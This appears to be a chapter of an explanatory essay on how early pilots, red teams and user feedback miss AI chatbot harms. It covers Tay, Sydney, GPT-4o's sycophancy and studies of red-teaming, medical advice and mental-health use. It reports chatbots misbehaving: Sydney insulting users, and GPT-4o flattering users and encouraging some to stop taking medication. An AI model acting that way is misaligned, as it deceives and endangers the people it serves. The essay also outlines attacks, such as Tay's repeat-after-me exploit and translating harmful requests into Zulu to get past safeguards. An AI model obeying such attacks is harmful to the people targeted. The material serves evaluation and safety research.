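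### Tay: success in China, failure in America

Microsoft had already had one bad experience trying to repeat a chatbot's success in another country. It launched XiaoIce, a chatbot designed to be good company, in China in 2014, and by early 2016 some 40 million people were using it. Peter Lee, then a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that XiaoIce's success made the company wonder whether a similar chatbot would be as popular in a very different culture. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24.

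Tay was soon using racist slurs and calling feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a weakness. One method was to ask Tay to repeat whatever they typed. He said Microsoft had stress-tested Tay and studied how diverse groups of people used it, but had overlooked this attack.

Selection explains more here than it does for Sydney. The damage was done by a small group of American Twitter users who wanted to make a corporate chatbot say appalling things in public. XiaoIce's users apparently included few people like them, or few who tried hard enough to succeed. As with the surveys that overstated vaccination, a large sample didn't correct for who was missing from it. Although forty million friendly conversations show that people enjoy talking to a chatbot, they are weak evidence of what a few hundred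 people determined to abuse it can do.

It would be wrong to attribute everything to the users, because Tay was also a separate system that worked in another language and posted its replies publicly. On Twitter, a prank can attract thousands of imitators within hours. An American trial in private messages might have recruited the right people and still missed the attack, because they would have had no audience.

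What counts as a failure also varies between countries. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging app QQ after the chatbot told users that its "China dream" was to go to America. An American tester would probably have found that reply charming. Tay's worst posts would have been unacceptable in either country, but a trial in one country can miss a harm because nobody there would think to report it.

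Scott said in 2023 that Tay had been a catalysing event for Microsoft, which had set out to avoid similar mistakes. Microsoft was more cautious in some respects with its next chatbot, Sydney, testing it for two years and admitting people from a waitlist instead of opening it to everyone on the first day. After Tay, Microsoft should also have found the forum posts easier to believe, since it already knew how badly a chatbot could behave once the public provoked it.

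### What companies learn from country-first pilots

Companies still introduce AI products in a few countries first, and they usually say so. In November 2025, OpenAI piloted group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Up to 20 people can share a group chat with ChatGPT, which has to work out from the conversation when to reply. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from early users. A week later, it announced the early feedback had been positive and began offering group chats worldwide.

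A week is long enough to find out whether people can set up a group and whether ChatGPT keeps interrupting them, but too short to learn much about slower problems, such as classmates using a shared chat to bully someone over a school term. Using four places instead of one was sensible, because a fault that appeared in all four would be unlikely to depend on local habits. But positive feedback from any number of countries has the same weakness as Bing's thumbs-up figure, because users can be pleased on average while a few have a terrible time.

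OpenAI had used India similarly a few months earlier, but to answer a commercial question. In August 2025 it launched a cheaper subscription there, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees a month, and said it would learn from the response before expanding to other countries. Indonesia followed in September and most of the world in January 2026. The Indian launch could show whether a low price would persuade people to start paying, but it was not a trial of a new model, and OpenAI did not present it as one.

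By that autumn, several companies were giving their subscriptions away in India. Bordoloi (2025) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* that Google offered customers of the mobile network Jio 18 months of its AI Pro plan, worth 35,100 rupees, and describes India as a key market in the competition for the next billion AI users. These offers weren't pilots, but they change what a future pilot in India would involve. Madhyamam puts ChatGPT's monthly users there at about 180 million. An unannounced test on even 1% of them would reach 1.8 million people, more than Microsoft let into the whole Bing preview in its first two weeks.

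### Testing on people without telling them

Sydney's users in India were testing an unfinished system, and according to the New Yorker they did not know they were using GPT-4. Matsakis criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test or its findings, and called such disclosure "the bare minimum" for a company that lists transparency among its principles.

The objection is partly about consent. A search engine that abruptly calls someone "alone and powerless" could do real harm to a person already in despair. People who know they are trying an experimental chatbot can decide not to use it, or at least have a reason not to take its insults seriously, but people who think they are using an ordinary search engine have neither protection. General terms of service that allow a company to test new features don't help much, since hardly anyone reads them and they don't describe the risk.

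Trying a chatbot in another country first also raises a question of fairness. The Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1979, says that researchers should not choose people simply because they are easy to use as subjects, and that those who bear the risks of research should be among those likely to benefit from it. It was written for medical and behavioural research, and product launches rarely have to follow it, but its reasoning applies here. Indian users could expect to benefit from a better Bing like everyone else, so the trial did not clearly fail the second test. Whether it failed the first depends on why Microsoft chose India, which the company has not explained. It would be defensible to choose a country because many people there search in English, but not because a scandal there would be less likely to reach American newspapers.

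NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that products should stay in the laboratory until companies have made them safe. It quotes the opposing view of Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing: "You have to get it out and test it with people." On this narrow point, Mehdi has the stronger argument. Microsoft's researchers had studied the chatbot's potential harms before the launch, but the company still did not foresee how people would use it. A product kept in the laboratory until nobody could find a fault might never come out, or might come out with faults that only the public would find.

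The best argument for a trial in a small market is that somebody has to be first, and a fault that reaches 10,000 people does less damage than one that reaches a million. This doesn't justify testing on people secretly, because the argument holds just as well if the 10,000 know what they are using. It also depends on the company learning from the trial. If the company misses the complaints and launches anyway, the first users have taken a risk for nothing, and everyone else faces the same risk later.

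Secrecy can have some scientific value, because people who know they are testing a chatbot may not behave as the public will. A company can reduce this problem by telling people that the chatbot is experimental but not which faults it is looking for. In Sydney's case, secrecy probably did more harm than good. If Microsoft had announced the trial, put a clearly labelled button for reporting problems beside each reply and told its support staff what Sydney was, the woman who complained in November would have known where to send her screenshots, and the agent who answered her would have known whom to call.

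## What expert testers find and what ordinary users find

The woman who complained about Sydney in November 2022 had come across its hostility by chance, whereas red-teamers look for such faults on purpose. Developers often rely on both red-teamers and feedback from early users. Each group is good at finding faults that the other tends to miss.

### How experts attack a model

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has organised outside red-teaming since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company first decides which risks it most needs to understand, then invites experts in those subjects. For GPT-4 it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the chance that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and biased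 images.

OpenAI then chooses which version to give the testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it is harder to use and behaves differently from the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access. Only access after release fully matches what the public gets, and by then the public already has the product.

The brief may be open-ended, or it may name a particular risk and kind of attacker. Testers write down each prompt and reply, how serious they think the failure is, and why. A campaign can last months. For instance, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on successive versions of GPT-4o between March and June 2024.

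Recent expert testing has concentrated on the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions red-teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for ways around its safeguards.

Red-teaming is very good at proving that a failure is possible. Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that it would sometimes unintentionally imitate the voice of the person talking to it. One recording is enough to prove that this can happen, even if the tester is unusual. OpenAI then built safeguards against this imitation and a repeatable test for later versions.

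### Why a count of failures is not a rate

Suppose red-teamers make 2,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, and 100 succeed. The success rate is 5%, but the rate in ordinary use depends on how often the public tries anything similar:

failures per conversation = share of conversations with such an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If the public is as skilled as the testers, a billion conversations will produce 50 failures when one in a million includes an attempt like this, and 50,000 when one in a thousand does. The red team's result would be the same in both cases.

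*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) presented one of the first large collections of attacks on language models. Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make its models "behave badly", and they made 38,961 attempts. The workers judged about 35% of these attempts successful, but this rate doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations would go wrong.

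The number of failures also depended heavily on a few people. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template with a word or two changed, because Anthropic paid them by the task. If a few of the most prolific workers had done less work, the number of failures would have fallen without any change in the models. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, they often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement score on a yes-or-no judgement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

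Counts are more useful for comparing models. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random without telling them which one they had. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a similar comparison, reporting that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming. This is good evidence of improvement on such requests, but it doesn't show how often people make them.

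If a red team finds no problems, that is even weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming study by Google DeepMind, compared three sets of red-team conversations with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the chatbot did something undesirable. It used software to sort all the conversations into 20 clusters by subject. The shares below come from its counts for five of those clusters.

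| Subject | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Public contest at DEF CON | DeepMind's testers | Flagged by ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25% | 2.1% |

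Advice was the most common subject of the conversations that users flagged, but all three red teams almost ignored it. Some of the difference may be an artefact. Users may have flagged merely annoying answers, and DeepMind's testers could not upload files, which real users might do. But red-teamers were looking for scandalous answers, which would explain why they seldom asked for ordinary advice.

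If all 2,000 attempts in the earlier example had failed, the rule of three would put the success rate for such attempts below about 0.15%. This would suggest that members of the public with less skill and patience than the testers would rarely succeed either. It would not show whether the chatbot gives bad advice on a dispute with a landlord, because no tester asked about one. Ganguli and colleagues saw the same problem in their own data. Their models had learned partly from computer code, yet they observed no attacks that asked for malicious code, because of what the workers chose to try and not because the models were safe.

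### GPT-4o: the experts were right

In April 2025, while OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its in-house experts noticed a fault that a test on ordinary users had missed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, which tracked users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the new version.

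Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that users in the test were more likely to come back to this version every day. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

The doubts came from staff who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave its users' approval more weight than its experts' unease.

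The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. People immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising terrible business ideas. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT also encouraged users to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

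The problem with OpenAI's A/B test was what it measured. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the company had picked unusual users. People enjoy flattery, at least for a while, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test therefore measured something close to what the model had been trained to maximise. A bigger sample would probably have shown the same approval with a smaller margin of error. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

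The experts had an advantage because they judged the model against OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and not just on whether they liked its answers. But this is only one case, and if the same staff find something off about most updates, OpenAI had some reason to discount their concerns. To know how much weight those concerns deserve, OpenAI would need to count how often the staff object to updates that turn out fine.

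OpenAI said afterwards that it would let this kind of objection block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. That may help less, because volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as other users do, and those who are keen on ChatGPT may enjoy it more.

Public complaints exposed the April update within two days, but they don't reliably reveal problems either. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged had also been too sycophantic. One of the first signs of trouble in March had been emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. Dai and colleagues point out that social media surfaces the problems that are likely to go viral. Absurd praise for a silly business idea spreads easily because it is funny, but a lonely person's growing attachment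 to a chatbot may never produce a complaint.

### Good medical advice that people could not use

The GPT-4o test measured whether users liked the answers, while a University of Oxford trial measured whether a model's answers helped people make the right decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 British adults and divided them into groups that each roughly matched the national population. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

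Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

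The people who used a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did. Using the model made them worse at naming relevant conditions, even though the model could name one 95% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

In the transcripts, models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants did little better than chance at picking out the correct ones. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a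 dark room.

A doctor red-teaming these models would probably have missed much of this. Doctors know which symptoms to mention and would recognise the right diagnosis in a list of wrong ones. They could catch the model's medical errors, but they would find it very hard to imitate a layperson who doesn't know to mention a stiff neck.

Simulated patients were not a good substitute for human participants either. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, which named a relevant condition 61% of the time. How well the models did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. Developers who use automated testers to test more cases should therefore be careful about treating them as stand-ins for the public.

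Participants in the trial imagined symptoms they did not have, and someone in real pain might describe theirs more fully or panic. The models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. A newer model might ask better questions and so lose less information, but a higher score on medical exams would not show that. In Bean and colleagues' data, a model sometimes scored above 80% on exam-style questions while people using the same model had success rates below 20%.

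*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts about 16 studies of how AI affects what people can do. The median study had 110 participants, and most studies recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. A randomised trial of people recruited in these ways can accurately measure AI's effect on them, but the result may be wrong for other people.

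### Which testers notice which harms

Whether experts or ordinary users provide better evidence depends on the harm.

| Harm | Expert testers | Ordinary early users |
|---|---|---|
| Rare technical misuse, such as help with a cyberattack | Strong: they have the skills and try repeatedly | Weak: few try, and those who succeed are unlikely to report it |
| Bad advice that a layperson misreads | Can spot a wrong answer but know too much to be misled by it | Strong if someone checks what they decide, weak if they only rate the answers |
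| Emotional dependence over months | May notice a manipulative tone but seldom use the system as a companion | Useful if the developer follows them for long enough and asks about more than satisfaction |
| Accidental misuse | Find only the misuses that someone has thought of | Strong at producing new misuses, but may not realise anything is wrong |

Emotional dependence is hard for both expert testers and ordinary users to detect. When outside red-teamers tried ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024, they thanked it more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The new voice prompted OpenAI to work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The testers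 had given a useful hint about the type of harm, but finding out who was most affected took a larger group and more time. Even then, heavy use could have been a cause of people's troubles or a response to them.

The most attached users may also be the most satisfied. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, and some of them protested strongly. An early cohort of such people would have given the model excellent ratings.

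Accidental misuse means using a system, without bad intent, for something it does not do safely. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the April update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Its safety tests before launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Early users can reveal such uses even when they report no faults, provided the developer looks at what they are doing, and experts can then test those uses thoroughly.

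### Who the red-teamers are

Expert cohorts have selection problems of their own. Of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers, 115 answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. About two thirds had a degree, twice the national share. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether any of this affected the results, because they had collected the attacks anonymously. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot, acknowledges that its crowdworkers might not reflect the chatbot's users and included too many people aged 25 to 34.

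DeepMind's STAR study tested the effect of background directly. Its 225 red-teamers had 8,360 conversations with a model, averaging about 16 turns each. In some conversations, they tried to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Members of the targeted group made half of these attempts. Other people then judged whether the model had broken the rules, and Weidinger and colleagues deliberately gave some conversations to people outside the group.

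Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, too close to distinguish from chance. (For the two combined, the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. The second is much closer to the separate results.)

In this study, insiders more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had said. An all-outsider panel would therefore have recorded less hate speech from the same model. But attackers from the targeted group were no more successful than other attackers at provoking hate speech.

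Later work suggests that insiders may still attack models differently. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many South Koreans look down on. In sessions of two to two and a half hours, each participant drew on their own experiences of discrimination to design conversations that brought out the same prejudice in a language model. Participants found the work stressful, and some came away with more negative thoughts about their own group, but it also gave them a sense of agency. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many of these faults other testers would have missed.

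Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven who had them. This was right, but it also removed people whom a prejudiced chatbot might hurt most. Less careful selection can have a similar effect. A red-teamer in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, described a team that tested for pornographic content. Men who were uncomfortable with the material left or moved to other work, and managers replaced them with women, whom they considered more "stable". Testers who stay in such a job are likely to be those who can tolerate the material, and what shocks them may differ from what shocks someone who comes across it unexpectedly.

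Language is a larger gap and has been studied less. STAR's testers attacked the model only in English. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) observes that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, and warns that harms to groups such as migrants or young people may go unexamined if the datasets leave out their concerns. This shows that tests are missing, but not how many faults they would find. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says that how to adapt its methods to other languages and cultures is an open question. Translating English attacks would be a start, but it would miss insults that exist only in Hindi or a stereotype about Korean universities.

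### Contests open to the public

Public red-teaming events are a compromise between testing by a few invited experts and releasing a model to everyone. The best known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people had up to 50 minutes each to find faults in chatbots from eight companies, and won points for completing set challenges.

In some ways the DEF CON contest came closer to everyday problems than Anthropic's crowdworkers had. About a quarter of its conversations in the STAR comparison fell into clusters about maths, facts or recommendations, compared with 2% of Anthropic's and 11% of those that ordinary users flagged. But contestants also spent a lot of time trying to extract passwords and personal data, and hardly any of their conversations fell into the separate cluster on advice, the users' most common subject. People at a hacker convention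 don't represent the public, but even a representative group would probably have behaved much the same when competing for points under time pressure.

Contests are better for finding faults that someone can demonstrate quickly. They bring in many people a developer wouldn't have thought to invite, and outsiders can see more of what happened than in a confidential campaign. They can't reveal dependence that takes months to develop, and a contestant trying to catch the chatbot out is unlikely to believe a wrong answer. An organiser who wanted to find misleading advice could drop the points and ask visitors to use the chatbot for something ordinary, such as making sense of a letter from a landlord. Experts could then check the visitors' decisions, as Bean and colleagues did in Oxford using doctors' answers.

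## People who arrive only when a product is open to everyone

Red-teamers, search enthusiasts and contestants at a hacker convention all set out to test something. A product open to everyone also attracts children, people in a mental health crisis, people who struggle to follow its answers and people who want to use it to hurt someone. Developers' rules exclude some of these people from early tests, while cost, language or lack of interest keeps others away. Some groups are so rare that a small test can miss them by chance.

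| Group | What keeps them out of early stages | Harm that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | Minimum ages, work email addresses and payment cards | Attachment to the chatbot, sexual content, missed signs of a crisis |
| People in a mental health crisis | Rarity, screening in formal studies, and crises that begin after the test ends | Replies that encourage a delusion or a suicidal plan |
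| Older people and less confident readers | Unfamiliar sign-up pages, price, and having no friends who use the product | Bad advice that they misread or can't check |
| Speakers of less-served languages | Poor answers in their language, or a launch in English only | Requests that the system refuses in English but not in their language |
| People with malicious aims | Vetting, and little reason to seek out an obscure product | Fraud and abuse of people who may never have used the product |

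### One or two testers, or 1.8 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table below applies these estimates to 1,000 testers and to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, assuming the shares have stayed the same.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Expected among 1,000 testers | Chance that 1,000 testers include nobody | Expected among 1.2 billion users |
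|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 | 22% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 | 22% | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so they can't be added up.

These odds assume that testers match the public. If early testers were only a fifth as likely as the public to show signs of psychosis or mania, the chance of including nobody with these signs would rise from 50% to 87%. Reading a random sample of messages would be even less productive, since OpenAI found these signs in only about one message in 10,000.

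Even a test that includes people in crisis may not reveal a harm. Suppose the chatbot responds dangerously to one in 100 users who show signs of suicidal planning (an invented figure). A developer would need about 200,000 representative testers for a week to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Among 1.2 billion users, there would be 18,000 such cases a week.

### How OpenAI made the estimates

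OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs it was looking for, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations. It acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to catch most rare cases will also raise false alarms.

Suppose that 70 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else will flag 56 people correctly and about 50 wrongly. Counting the flags would put the rate at 0.11% instead of the true 0.07%. A system that misses more people and raises fewer false alarms could underestimate the rate. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates alongside its estimates, and warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods and its users changed.

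The estimate depends even more on what counts as a mental health conversation. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They counted 0.21% of the conversations when they required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, 23 times as many, when they included any conversation that touched on mental health. In a check against human reviewers, a third of the conversations the model flagged were false alarms, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations unrelated to mental health. At that rate, it would flag about 5% of a collection that contained no mental health conversations, which is about the same as the wider estimate.

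OpenAI's figures are also weekly. The share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they were the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they were entirely different people each week. The estimates count people who showed signs of distress to ChatGPT, not people it harmed. Many would have been in distress without it, and some may have received good help.

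Demographic information would not have identified all of these people in advance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. A developer could easily have invited someone like her to an early test, but would have been wrong to expect her to file a report.

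### ChatGPT's users kept changing for years

People keep arriving long after a product opens to everyone. ChatGPT was free and open to the public from 30 November 2022, but its first users differed considerably from later ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used first names to estimate the balance between men and women. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put the share with typically feminine names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. The balance varies widely between countries. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, men still sent most of the messages in 2026, so many women there may not have started using ChatGPT yet.

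By May 2025, ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A year later, more than half of its adult users mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had made the largest percentage gains in their share of users since July 2023.

Older people have been slower to start using ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages in their sample from adults who gave their age. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which tracked browsing on American home computers, found that younger households were more likely to have used ChatGPT and that the gap widened over time. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 have recently been sending a larger share of messages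 than a year earlier in almost every country, with gains of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

None of these studies measured whether newcomers are harmed more often, but it is plausible that older people and those with limited literacy are. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, people left out symptoms and could not tell the model's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. Someone who finds writing difficult may leave out more, and someone who has never seen a chatbot invent a fact has less reason to check its answer.

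Newcomers explain much less of the change in what people use ChatGPT for. Deming found that existing users accounted for most of the growth in non-work messages. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economics blog's review of the study, non-work messages made up a somewhat larger share of what later users sent. But the differences were small, and most messages in every sign-up group were unrelated to work.

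Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern for more personal conversations. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classified a conversation as expressive if the user mainly shared emotions, statements or reflections. For 449 people with long enough histories, they compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The expressive share of conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and increased for 81% of these users. People who had started at different times changed in parallel, so the rise did not come from late arrivals.

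A developer could therefore have learned a lot about expressive use by following its first users for longer, but not about Burmese speakers who had not yet signed up. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's own sample was also unusual. They recruited people who do paid online tasks and were willing to share their histories. Two thirds were men, and all were comfortable with computers.

### Children and companion chatbots

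Developers often exclude children from early tests because of privacy law, research ethics or the fear of a scandal. Charging for early access can have a similar effect. Snapchat, for instance, gave its My AI chatbot to paying subscribers before releasing it to the rest of its largely young audience.

Once a chatbot is widely available, children use it in large numbers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* cites a 2026 survey which found that 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot. McBain and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a third of these users had at some point taken a serious matter to a chatbot instead of a person. These figures show that many children use chatbots for emotional support, but they don't measure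 how many come to harm.

Several families have sued AI companies over relatives' deaths. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. In August 2025, the parents of an American high school student sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to take his own life. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), by February 2026 a court had brought several mental health cases against the company into one proceeding in California, and lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court.

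Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

A rule like that depends on knowing who is a minor. OpenAI asks people their age when they sign up, and in January 2026 it announced that it would also estimate age from activity, conversation topics and other clues. On 18 August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools for users it knows or suspects are 13 to 17. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. After the launch, ChatGPT still failed to suggest suitable help in more than a quarter of the cases where child psychiatrists had decided in advance that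 it should. Some test accounts listed the user's age as 19, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13.

The testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. The four alerts Common Sense Media did receive came from accounts it had used for weeks of testing. This was a small trial from accounts in one part of California, and the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds. It is still good evidence that a parent should not rely on the alerts.

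Misstated ages distort the evidence about children as well as weakening their protection. If a 13-year-old registers as an adult and comes to harm, the developer will count the harm as an adult's and may believe it has no data on children. Parents who use parental controls are also self-selected. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media argues that these controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. A trial among families who had linked their accounts could show that alerts worked well for them but reveal little about children in other families.

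### Safeguards that work in English

People who speak a language that AI models handle poorly can be missing from early evidence even when they have access. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot in 2024. In places where AI models handled the main local languages poorly, people used English more than the number of English speakers there would suggest. A Nigerian who tests a product in English may therefore provide no evidence about how well it works in Hausa. Daepp and Slaughter also excluded people with fewer than five conversations, which would remove anyone who tried their own language, got a useless answer and gave up.

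The subject of a conversation also influences its language. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 89% of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to do a task were in English, compared with 69% of the expressive ones. Most of this gap came from differences in topic. A pilot built around office work in India would therefore include few of the personal conversations people have in Hindi or Tamil.

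Safety training has sometimes carried over badly from English to other languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave usable help with about 1% of the English requests and 53% of the Zulu ones. Someone who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of the requests.

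Suppose that 1% of harmful requests to such a model were in Zulu and the rest were in English. The Zulu requests would account for about a third of all the failures, and a test in English would find none of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the gap in today's models may be much smaller. The experiment also tested requests for dangerous help, not how well the model would respond to a frightened person writing in Zulu.

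Many latecomers have few alternatives to the product. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle mental health crises, notes that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. An early tester in California who gets a poor answer about a relative's delusions can probably call a doctor, but someone in a country with hardly any psychiatrists may have to act on that answer.

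### People who come to do harm

People who want to commit fraud or harass someone have little reason to join a waitlist for an unknown product, and a developer that vets its testers will try to keep them out. Suppose that one person in 100,000 wants to seriously misuse a chatbot. A test with 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including even one of them, while 1.2 billion users would include about 12,000.

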